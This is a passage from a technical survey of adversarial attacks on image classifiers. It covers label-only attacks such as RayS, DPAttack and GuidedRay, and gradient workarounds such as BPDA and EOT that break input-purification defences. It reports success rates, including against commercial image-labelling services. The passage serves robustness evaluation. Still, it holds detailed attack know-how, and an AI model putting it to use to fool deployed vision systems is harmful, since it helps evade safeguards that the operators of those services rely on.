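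Attacks need more queries when images are larger or when they are targeted, meaning the attacker chooses the wrong label the model must give. On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance after 20,000 queries was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones, compared with 2.71 and 40.92 for the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump had still not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

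### RayS

Another family of attacks searches for the direction d in which the decision boundary is closest to the original image x. Measuring the distance to the boundary along d, written g(d), takes several queries because it requires a binary search. Sign-OPT, one of these attacks, tests many slightly altered directions to estimate how g changes, and then adjusts d.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops the gradient estimate. It considers only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, so each pixel value goes up or down by the same amount r. Chen and Gu chose these directions because white-box attacks with an ℓ∞ limit mostly end up changing every value by the full amount allowed. An image with n pixel values has 2ⁿ such directions, but the attacker can search by flipping signs and needs no step size.

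RayS starts with a direction whose entries are all +1, which brightens the whole image. It then flips the signs in one block of entries and submits a single image at the smallest radius that has worked so far. If the model labels this image correctly, the new direction is unlikely to be better, and the attack moves on after one query. If the label is wrong, a binary search finds the new, smaller radius. (The published pseudocode swaps the two branches of this search.) After trying every block, RayS cuts the blocks in half and repeats the process. Large blocks work well early on because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign.

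Suppose a grey image has four pixels, and the label changes once 4c₁ + c₂ − 3c₃ + c₄ reaches 24, where c₁ to c₄ are the changes in brightness. Brightening all four pixels by r makes the sum 3r, so the label changes at r = 8. At that r, darkening all four does not change the label, and neither does darkening only the first two and brightening the rest. Darkening only the last two makes the sum 7r, which reaches 24 at r ≈ 3.4. RayS then flips the sign of one pixel at a time. Flipping any of the first three fails to change the label at this smaller r, but brightening the fourth again makes the sum 9r and lowers r to about 2.7, the smallest value for any combination of signs. Only two of these seven flips needed a binary search.

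Chen and Gu gave each attack up to 10,000 queries on each of 1,000 images. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images and HopSkipJump on 99.7%, but RayS needed a median of 344 queries and HopSkipJump 714. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a limit of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images and HopSkipJump on 19.9%.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the original HopSkipJump results. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their images were well within 0.05. They used a small sample from ten classes, which may explain some of the gap. The later comparison may also have used a weaker configuration of HopSkipJump. RayS's advantage on CIFAR-10 is therefore better established than its fivefold lead on ImageNet.

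### Smoother noise, geometry and borrowed gradients

Brunner and colleagues kept the Boundary Attack's random walk but changed how it draws its steps. Their version uses low-frequency noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, and concentrates the changes where the current image differs most from the original. It can also bias each step towards the gradient of a substitute model. The attack still uses the target's labels to decide whether to keep a step.

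Geometric attacks make assumptions about the shape of the boundary instead. In the two-dimensional example, a circle whose diameter runs from the original at (0, 0) to the current point at (6, 8) passes through (6, 0), the closest point on the boundary. Such a circle passes through the closest point on any flat boundary, because the shortest line to the boundary meets it at a right angle. CGBA, a 2023 attack, runs its binary search along half of such a circle. One end of the arc is adversarial and the other is the original, so the arc must cross the boundary even if the boundary is curved. Every other point on the arc is closer to the original than the current point is.

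In high dimensions, the attacker has to choose a plane in which to draw the circle. CGBA uses queries to estimate the direction of the boundary and chooses the plane based on that estimate. SurFree skips the estimate and tries many directions instead.

Xu and colleagues returned to ray search and added momentum, a standard way of speeding up optimisation. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a running record of its past moves and estimates the gradient of g slightly ahead of the current direction. They prove that its error after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof applies to an idealised version of the attack and requires g to be smooth and convex, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

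A second version, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from substitute models to its random directions. It measures on the target how much each borrowed gradient helps, which limits the harm a poor substitute can do. Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with two undefended models, Inception-v4 and the newer Swin Transformer. These are some of the mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks:

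| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Biased boundary attack | One substitute | 28.44 | 14.19 | 29.37 | 14.08 |
| SurFree | None | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| CGBA-H, a variant of CGBA | Smaller search space | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
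| ARS-OPT-S | Smaller search space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT | Two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the query budget. The biased boundary attack and SurFree beat HopSkipJump on both models at 2,000 queries but lost to it at 10,000. Momentum alone makes no clear difference early on, since ARS-OPT was slightly behind HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries.

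The largest early gains come from extra information about which directions to search. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203, and by the formula above this makes its estimates about five times better aligned with the part of the gradient that lies in that space. PARS-OPT gains even more from its substitutes, but only if they resemble the target. On Swin, its mean distance at 2,000 queries was 29.26 when the only substitute was a ResNet-50, and 12.73 after Xu and colleagues added ConViT, which is a transformer like Swin. An evaluator who uses an undefended network as the substitute for a purified one may face a similar mismatch.

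Substitutes also helped less with targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT-S had a mean distance of 7.38, compared with 12.32 for PARS-OPT with two substitutes.

### Sign search since RayS

RayS uses most of its queries to measure radii precisely, but much of that precision is unnecessary early in the search. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues) compares two candidate directions without measuring the radius of either. It creates the candidates by flipping each of two neighbouring blocks in turn, then tests both at the same radius. If only one is adversarial, the attack keeps it, because it reaches the boundary at a smaller radius. If both are adversarial, the attack tries smaller radii until the results differ. If neither is adversarial at the current best radius, the attack keeps the old direction.

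The quickest way to find which of two directions has the closer boundary is to test both at the median of the likely boundary distances. Each direction then has an even chance of being adversarial, so two independent directions give different results half the time. The comparison therefore takes two attempts on average, or four queries. A binary search to RayS's precision of about 0.001 can take ten queries for a single direction.

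Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, also improved the starting direction with an attack called DPAttack. RayS and ADBA start by brightening the whole image, which is a poor way to fool a classifier. DPAttack measures how much each spatial frequency varies across the original image, draws noise with the same mix of frequencies, and keeps only the sign of each value, all without using any queries. On a ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 in RayS's starting direction.

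DPAttack then searches by flipping signs in units that follow the pattern of the starting noise. Each unit is a group of neighbouring entries with the same sign, and the attack always flips it as a whole. With noise built from 8 × 8 pixel blocks, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 units instead of 150,528 separate values. RayS uses equal-sized blocks that cut across such patterns, so a single flip can improve some pixels and make others worse.

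Liu and colleagues also explain why sign search works without a gradient estimate. They prove that under certain regularity conditions, RayS's choices approximate the sign of the true gradient, which is the direction FGSM uses. The match can be partial, since in earlier experiments they cite, getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries fooled a network on more than 70% of images.

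Liu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images and an undefended ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The success rates were:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

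DPAttack has a large lead at 50 queries but none at 5,000. The perturbation limit is also more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Low query counts matter most to someone attacking a commercial service. With the same perturbation limit, DPAttack fooled image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu on 75% to 100% of images, with a median of 21 to 23 queries per success, while ADBA fooled them on 33% to 83%.

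Much of DPAttack's advantage over RayS disappears on models that resist attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% and 22.5% of images within 1,000 queries, while RayS succeeded on 20.5%. The test used 200 images, so the larger gap, two percentage points, is a difference of four images.

These sign searches were all built for untargeted attacks. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, found that RayS does badly when the attacker wants a particular label, because flipping signs at random rarely leads to that class at any radius. On ImageNet, no targeted RayS attack succeeded in 5,000 queries, even with a perturbation limit of 0.2, which allows plainly visible changes.

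GuidedRay starts from a picture of the target class and sets its search direction using only whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the original. This loses so much information that only 10% of these directions reach the target class on ImageNet, compared with 0.5% for directions from pictures of other classes. The attack therefore rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the picture to produce more directions, and tests each with one query until one works. It then uses RayS's block search. With one picture per attack and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 0.03, against 51.8% for HopSkipJump and 38.9% for RayS. On ImageNet it succeeded on 40.2%, rising to 77.4% with 30 pictures of the target class.

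Adversarial training reduced GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 5.7%. The other attacks Yuan and colleagues ran on the adversarially trained network succeeded on at most 1.3% of images.

### Matching the attack to the norm

An evaluator has to choose an attack that minimises the distance in which the defender states the limit.

| Attack | Distance it minimises |
|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, biased boundary attack | ℓ2 |
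| SurFree, CGBA | ℓ2 |
| Sign-OPT, ARS-OPT, PARS-OPT | ℓ2 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 or ℓ∞, in separate versions |
| RayS, ADBA | ℓ∞, for untargeted attacks |
| DPAttack | Mainly ℓ∞, for untargeted attacks |
| GuidedRay | ℓ∞, mainly for targeted attacks |

As with the Boundary Attack, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if it was minimising a different distance from the one being evaluated. In Chen and Gu's test on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Sign-OPT succeeded on 60.1% of images under the ℓ∞ limit, while PGD succeeded on all of them. An evaluator who used only Sign-OPT would have wrongly concluded that the network was robust on about 40% of the images it normally classifies correctly.

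RayS is just as poorly suited to an ℓ2 limit. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, r, so r would have to be below about 2.3/255 to meet an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

Some recent attacks don't minimise pixel distance. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The attack runs CGBA's search on the code, decodes the original and altered codes, and adds the difference between the two results to the original image. The search minimises the change to the code, but a small change to the code can still change some pixels a lot. An evaluator who uses such an attack against a purifier with an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit therefore has to measure how far each finished image is from the original and discard those that exceed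 the limit.

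## How purifiers spoil the gradients an attacker needs

Decision-based attacks need many queries, so an evaluator with white-box access to the defended model would normally use gradients instead. A purifier can make those gradients zero, random or impractical to compute, even though adversarial examples still exist. White-box attackers can work around each of these problems, but each workaround relies on an assumption about the purifier.

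### Where the purifier enters the chain rule

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the submitted image x, but the classifier receives the purified image u = g(x). The chain rule connects the two:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = g(x).

J is the purifier's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th purified pixel value changes with the j-th input value. For a CIFAR-10 image, J is 3,072 by 3,072. Software rarely constructs the full matrix. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works back from the loss to the image, multiplying by one layer's derivatives at a time.

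Suppose a purifier replaces both pixels of a two-pixel image with their average, so that every entry of J is 0.5, and the classifier's gradient is (0.7, −0.5). An attacker who ignored the purifier would brighten the first pixel and darken the second by the same amount, and the averaging would cancel the change. Multiplying the gradient by J gives (0.1, 0.1), so the attacker should brighten both pixels. Raising each by 4 then increases the loss by about 0.8.

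That purifier changes the gradient but leaves it useful, so it does not cause gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, rather than masking that a network learns in training. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which they divided into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

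### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the purifier contains a step with no useful derivative. Rounding is the simplest case. The 3-bit filter described earlier groups brightness into bands of 32. Suppose it returns the lower edge of each band, and a one-pixel classifier outputs "dog" when the purified value g(x) is above 110 and "cat" otherwise. The classifier's score is g(x) − 110.

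| Input x | Purified value g(x) | Score | Label | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 96 | −14 | cat | 0 |
| 127 | 96 | −14 | cat | 0 |
| 129 | 128 | 18 | dog | 0 |

The classifier's derivative is 1 everywhere, but the filter's is 0 inside every band, so the combined gradient, which is their product, is also 0 there. PGD starting at 126 therefore does not move, although a change of 3 would flip the label. An attack that only compared labels would detect the flip as soon as it tried 129.

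JPEG compression also spoils gradients, because it rounds. It converts each 8 × 8 block of pixels into spatial frequencies, divides the strength of each frequency by a fixed number and rounds the result. In 2017 Richard Shin and Dawn Song replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, which made JPEG differentiable and allowed gradient attacks to work. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 5,000 ImageNet images. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, 400 steps of PGD cut accuracy from 71% to 0.26%.

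Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is a more general repair. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, but computes gradients as if a differentiable stand-in had been there. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker submits 126, the filter returns 96, and the classifier's slope at 96 is 1. BPDA gives a gradient of 1, so PGD raises the pixel, and a step of 3 changes the label.

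The usual justification for the identity is that g(x) ≈ x, since a purifier is supposed to return roughly the same picture. This isn't sufficient, because two functions with similar values can have very different slopes, as the rounding filter and the identity do. BPDA works on the filter because the output rises as fast as the input over several bands, so the average slope is useful to the attacker even though the exact slope isn't. Individual BPDA steps are still somewhat wrong, and Athalye and colleagues found that the attack often needs extra iterations to compensate.

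They also found that the real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. If the identity function replaces it in both the forward and backward passes, the attack targets only the classifier.

The stand-in doesn't have to be the identity function. Thermometer encoding, another of the 2018 defences, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones that fills with ones as the pixel gets brighter. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp, but only in the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

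### Random purifiers and EOT

A stochastic gradient depends on the random numbers the purifier drew. A 2018 defence by Cihang Xie and colleagues has stochastic gradients because it enlarges each image by a random amount and then pads it to a fixed size in a random position. DiffPure has them too, because it adds fresh noise on each run.

The gradient from one run is correct for that run but may be misleading for the next. Suppose four runs give gradients of 0.9, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.2 for the same pixel. The average is 0.2, so brightening the pixel helps the attack overall. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so an attacker who relied on a single run would move the pixel the wrong way half the time.

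Expectation over Transformation (EOT) uses this average at every step:

∇ₓ E[L(f(g(x)), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(g_k(x)), y),

where g₁ to g_K are K separate runs of the purifier. The attacker has to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw next. EOT also assumes that each run has a usable gradient and that K is large enough. The random error shrinks with the square root of K, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs.

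Xie and colleagues tested their defence against an attack on a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. EOT samples the patterns instead of listing them all, and cut accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues got this result even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

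Attacks on some purifiers need both BPDA and EOT. Guo and colleagues tested five input transformations as defences: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, random cropping and rescaling, total variance minimisation (which drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly) and image quilting (which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images). The best kept accuracy above 60% under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, identity BPDA against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, and both BPDA and EOT against total variance minimisation and quilting. Even for the strongest transformation, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation limit that Guo and colleagues considered, and the attacker could choose which wrong label the classifier gave every time.

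Guo and colleagues credited much of their defence's strength to randomness that the attacker could not see. Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how the randomness works, and they accepted that quilting may work better against one who doesn't.

Researchers still use this combination when they test new purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) averages ten runs per gradient and uses the identity for the backward pass. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) does much the same with a diffusion purifier for speech recordings, because exact gradients would take too much computation. Its adaptive test still left out one rival defence, because that defence runs the diffusion model three times per input.

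### Long purifiers: PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Many purifiers repeat a small change many times. If a purifier has N steps, its Jacobian is a product of N matrices:

J = J_N · … · J₂ · J₁.

Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% at each step ends up at less than 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each step ends up almost 14,000 times larger. Uniform shrinking would do little harm to a PGD attack, because PGD discards the size of the gradient. But the steps shrink some directions far more than others, and numerical errors can swamp what is left.

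PixelDefend, a purifier from 2018, uses a generative model that estimates how probable an image is, one pixel at a time. It searches for the most probable image within a small distance of the input and passes that image to the classifier. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031, close to 8/255. They dismissed an attack through the whole purifier because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. Identity BPDA avoids both problems because it never differentiates the search, and it cut accuracy to 9%. It suits PixelDefend unusually well because PixelDefend searches only near its input, which keeps g(x) close to x.

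Defense-GAN was harder to attack. Its designers had tried to attack it by differentiating through its search for the best-matching generated image. Even with no limit on how much an image could be changed, their attack fooled the weakest version on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had broken down during the search.

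They first tried reparameterisation, which changes the variable that the attacker optimises. Instead of adjusting pixels, the attacker adjusts the generator's input z to minimise

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label and c sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient passes through the generator once and never enters the purifier's search. This works if the purifier returns every generated image unchanged, that is, if g(G(z)) = G(z). Against an ideal Defense-GAN that met this condition, the attack would have succeeded on every image, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed without a defence.

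The real Defense-GAN does not meet this condition because its search is imperfect. An attack that used BPDA on the real purifier succeeded on 45% of images. The identity is probably a poor stand-in for this purifier, because the generator can only approximate the input and the search does not reliably find the best approximation. The flawed search thus made Defense-GAN harder to attack than a perfect version would have been. This is a weak reason to trust it, since a better attack might still succeed.

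### Exact gradients by recomputing steps

An attacker who backpropagates through a diffusion purifier often runs out of memory before the gradients become useless, because ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result from every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB diffusion model for 256 × 256 pixel images that can need 25 GB of memory to track five denoising steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* lists 20 purifiers and marks 11 of them as likely or liable to exhaust memory.

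Nie and colleagues computed gradients through DiffPure with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising process instead of storing the steps. The method needs little memory, but its gradients are approximate.

Checkpointing gives exact gradients by recomputing steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, apply it to purifiers as follows:

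1. Run the purifier forwards, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Reload the image and noise from the last step, recompute that step, and multiply the gradient by its Jacobian.
3. Discard the intermediate results and repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

The attack has to reuse the saved noise, because fresh noise would give the gradient of a different run. For 1,500 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, the saved images and noise take up about 37 MB as 32-bit numbers. In a test on one image, checkpointing's GPU memory use stayed constant while the running time doubled, and standard backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. On DiffPure, Du and colleagues measured 18 minutes per image for checkpointing and 23 for the adjoint method.

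Their most striking result concerns an energy-based purifier, which Hill had helped to design. It uses a network U that gives natural-looking images a low value, called their energy. Each of its 1,500 steps moves the image towards lower energy and adds noise:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + η · noise.

On 510 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations limited to 8/255, the purifier kept 49.8% accuracy under identity BPDA with EOT, but only 6.1% under exact gradients with EOT.

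That comparison used a retrained version of the purifier. The original network is built from straight-line pieces, which makes the second derivatives of U zero almost everywhere. The Jacobian of each step is

J = I − (η²/2) · H,

where I is the Jacobian of the identity and H is the matrix of second derivatives. When H is zero, J equals I, so the exact gradient is the same as the one from identity BPDA and works no better. Du and colleagues therefore trained a smooth version, and its collapse is the 6.1% result. The original still scored 53.5% in their tests. It is hard to believe that the original is truly robust when a close relative is so weak, but exact gradients alone did not break it.

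### Masking by accident

A programming mistake can mask gradients as thoroughly as a design choice. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, built a purifier around CLIP, a network that matches pictures with written descriptions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, or embedding, and CLIPure purifies the embedding instead of the pixels. In ten steps, it moves the embedding z towards values that it estimates to be more typical of clean images:

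zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + η · ∇log p(zₖ).

One version, CLIPure-Diff, estimates the probability p with a diffusion model. The other, CLIPure-Cos, measures how closely the embedding matches that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a". Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff and 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos under AutoAttack's gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Each purification step contains a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through it needs second derivatives, as with the energy-based purifier. PyTorch, the software library Zhang and colleagues used, keeps the information for second derivatives only if the programmer sets create_graph to True. They had left it at its default, False, so PyTorch treated each ∇log p as if it did not depend on the image. The attack still ran, but its gradient calculation omitted part of the chain rule.

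Zhang and colleagues have since added an appendix that explains the fault and reports new tests. Under Square Attack, a score-based attack that uses no gradients, CLIPure-Cos kept less than 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as CLIP with no defence. It purified almost nothing because each step is at right angles to the current embedding and so large that the embedding's direction swings back and forth, ending roughly where it started after ten steps. This also explains why CLIPure-Cos had stayed so accurate on clean images.

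CLIPure-Diff kept 74.6% accuracy under Square Attack, which is black-box, but only 0.1% under BPDA, which is white-box. The paper's appendix nevertheless concludes that this version is exceedingly robust, which can be true only against Square Attack.

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn that an evaluation with this kind of mistake tests a defence that is easier to attack than the real one. When they attack purifiers that run an optimisation loop, they keep the whole loop in the gradient calculation, including the second derivatives.

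Gradients can also disappear without a purifier. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained on images from ballots. The networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, so the attack had no gradient to follow. This happened because of the limited precision of the numbers PyTorch uses on Nvidia graphics chips, and a modified loss function solved the problem.

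### Why BPDA suits some purifiers and not others

Identity BPDA takes little compute and is easy to program, but it works on only some purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, attributes the difference to how much each purifier alters a clean image. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG alter it so little that the identity is a reasonable stand-in for them, but diffusion purifiers alter it too much.

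For the averaging purifier at the start of this section, the identity gradient was (0.7, −0.5), and following it produced a change that the purifier erased completely. A diffusion purifier also erases many patterns but lets others through. An attacker who follows the identity gradient treats all of them as if they survived, and so uses much of the allowed change on patterns that never reach the classifier. A real mean filter erases less than the two-pixel version, because smooth changes pass through it largely intact.

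An experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The attacker computed adversarial examples through a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, limiting perturbations to 4/255, then tried them on other purifiers. With identity BPDA and EOT, the examples fooled the classifier on 77.6% of images behind a mean filter, 81.8% behind a Gaussian filter and 54.2% behind JPEG, but only 15.8% behind DiffPure. Using the small purifier's real gradients instead raised success against DiffPure to 63.6%.

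These were transfer attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the identity fits each target. One exception to the pattern is SSNI, a diffusion purifier that adjusts the amount of noise to each image. Identity BPDA succeeded on 64.0% of images behind SSNI, more than against JPEG. Du and colleagues provide more direct evidence from attacks on DiffPure itself, which kept about twice as much accuracy under identity BPDA as under exact gradients.

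Compression does not always suit BPDA either. Räber and colleagues tested JPEG and several compressors based on neural networks, using a ResNet-50, a limit of 4/255 and ten steps of PGD. Besides the identity, they tried a trained stand-in, a separate network that had learnt to imitate each compressor's output. These are some of the accuracies:

| Compressor | No attack | Its own gradients | Identity BPDA | Trained stand-in |
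|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (smoothed for its own gradients) | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, high-realism setting | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior clearly masks its gradients. Replacing them with random numbers made almost no difference to the attack, but using either of the two substitute gradients broke the defense, so an evaluator who ran only exact gradients would have overrated it. The identity works as a substitute because Hyperprior reproduces its input faithfully. HiFiC and CRDR, like diffusion purifiers, fill in realistic texture that was not in the compressed data. Against them the identity was the weakest of the three methods, and an evaluator who ran only BPDA would have overrated HiFiC.

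Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR's remaining accuracy comes from its realism and not from gradient masking, since attacks using its own gradients work better than those using any substitute at this limit. But ten attack steps were too few to show this. On a smaller sample, increasing the steps from 10 to 400 cut CRDR's accuracy from 36.1% to 19.2%. Its loss also varied almost six times as much from point to point as the bare classifier's, so some of the remaining accuracy may still be due to masking.

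## What it means when a label-only attack beats a gradient attack

The accuracy a purifier keeps under attacks that use exact gradients, BPDA and EOT may not reflect its robustness. If a decision-based attack then breaks images that the gradient attacks could not, the gradient attacks missed adversarial examples, and the accuracy measured with them overstated the purifier's robustness.

### The subset argument

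A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. They can run the Boundary Attack on their own copy of the model, using only its labels. The best white-box attack must therefore break at least as many images as the best label-only attack. Carlini and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks should, in principle, outperform gradient-free ones.

This argument is about what attackers can do, but an evaluator tests particular algorithms, and PGD is only one of those a white-box attacker could try. If a label-only attack breaks more images than PGD, then PGD, as the evaluator ran it, was not the best attack available.

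It is surprising when a label-only attack beats a gradient attack, because a gradient normally gives an attacker far more information than a label does. Carlini and colleagues expect very few images to resist a gradient attack but fall to a gradient-free one, and they treat a white-box attack that does worse overall than a gradient-free one as strong evidence of gradient masking.

The comparison is fair only if both attacks use the same images and the same perturbation limit in the same norm, and both target the complete defended model. A label-only attack with a looser limit could beat PGD on any network.

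### How distillation hides the gradient but not the label

Defensive distillation shows why masking can stop a gradient attack and leave a label-only attack unaffected. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary networks. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. The designer trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then uses the second network at T = 1.

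Returning to T = 1 masks the gradient. Suppose the second network was trained at T = 100 and gives an image of a cat a logit of 300 for "cat" and 100 for "dog". At T = 100, the softmax uses 3 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 88%. At T = 1, it uses 300 and 100, and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as 0 and the probability of "cat" as 1.

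The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. At T = 1, its derivative with respect to each logit is pᵢ − 1 for the true class and pᵢ for any other class. Here all these derivatives are 0, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the image is also 0 and PGD does not change the image.

The label does not depend on the temperature, because it is the class with the largest logit, and dividing every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest. The network's decision boundary is therefore the same at T = 1 and T = 100, and the Boundary Attack would follow the same path given the same random draws. A score-based attack would have more trouble, because the probability of "cat" would stay at exactly 1 for most small changes to the image.

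A white-box attacker can avoid the problem too. Brendel and colleagues note that distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from close to 100% to 0.5%, but that attackers restored it to almost 100% by using the gradients of the logits instead.

### Tests on models with no useful gradients

Brendel and colleagues distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, and with the Boundary Attack. The scores are again median squared changes per pixel value, so lower is stronger:

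| Attack | MNIST, standard (×10⁻³) | MNIST, distilled (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10, standard (×10⁻⁶) | CIFAR-10, distilled (×10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | Fails | 25 | Fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 13 |

The Boundary Attack's changes, measured in ℓ2 distance, were larger on the distilled networks than on the undistilled ones, by 8% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, which understates the difference on CIFAR-10. But the median distance on the distilled CIFAR-10 network was only about 0.20, well within RobustBench's limit of 0.5.

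FGSM is a weak attack, and Carlini and colleagues later advised against using it as the only attack in an evaluation. The recovery of attack success with logit gradients is better evidence that distillation masked the gradients and did little else.

Chen and colleagues attacked a distilled MNIST network with HopSkipJump. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as the white-box Carlini & Wagner attack. The Boundary Attack produced no adversarial examples within 1,000 queries, so an evaluator who ran it with that budget would have seen no sign of gradient masking.

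HopSkipJump was also tested on a model that has no gradients. The model turns every pixel fully black or fully white, much like a one-bit version of the bit-depth filter, and passes the result to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. With the cut-off at 10% of full brightness, about 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within an ℓ2 distance of 3 of the original images after 1,000 queries. The attack worked even though its theory assumes a smooth decision boundary, which this model lacks.

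Moving the cut-off to 50% made the model harder to attack. Some of this robustness is real, because more than 91% of MNIST pixel values are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and an attacker has to change them by at least 0.4 to flip them. HopSkipJump took 3,000 queries to bring the median distance down to 3, while the Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries. An evaluator who used only the Boundary Attack would have overestimated the filter's protection.

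### Counting image by image

For each image that the model classifies correctly to begin with, the gradient attack either succeeds or fails, and so does the label-only attack. Each of the four combinations supports a different conclusion:

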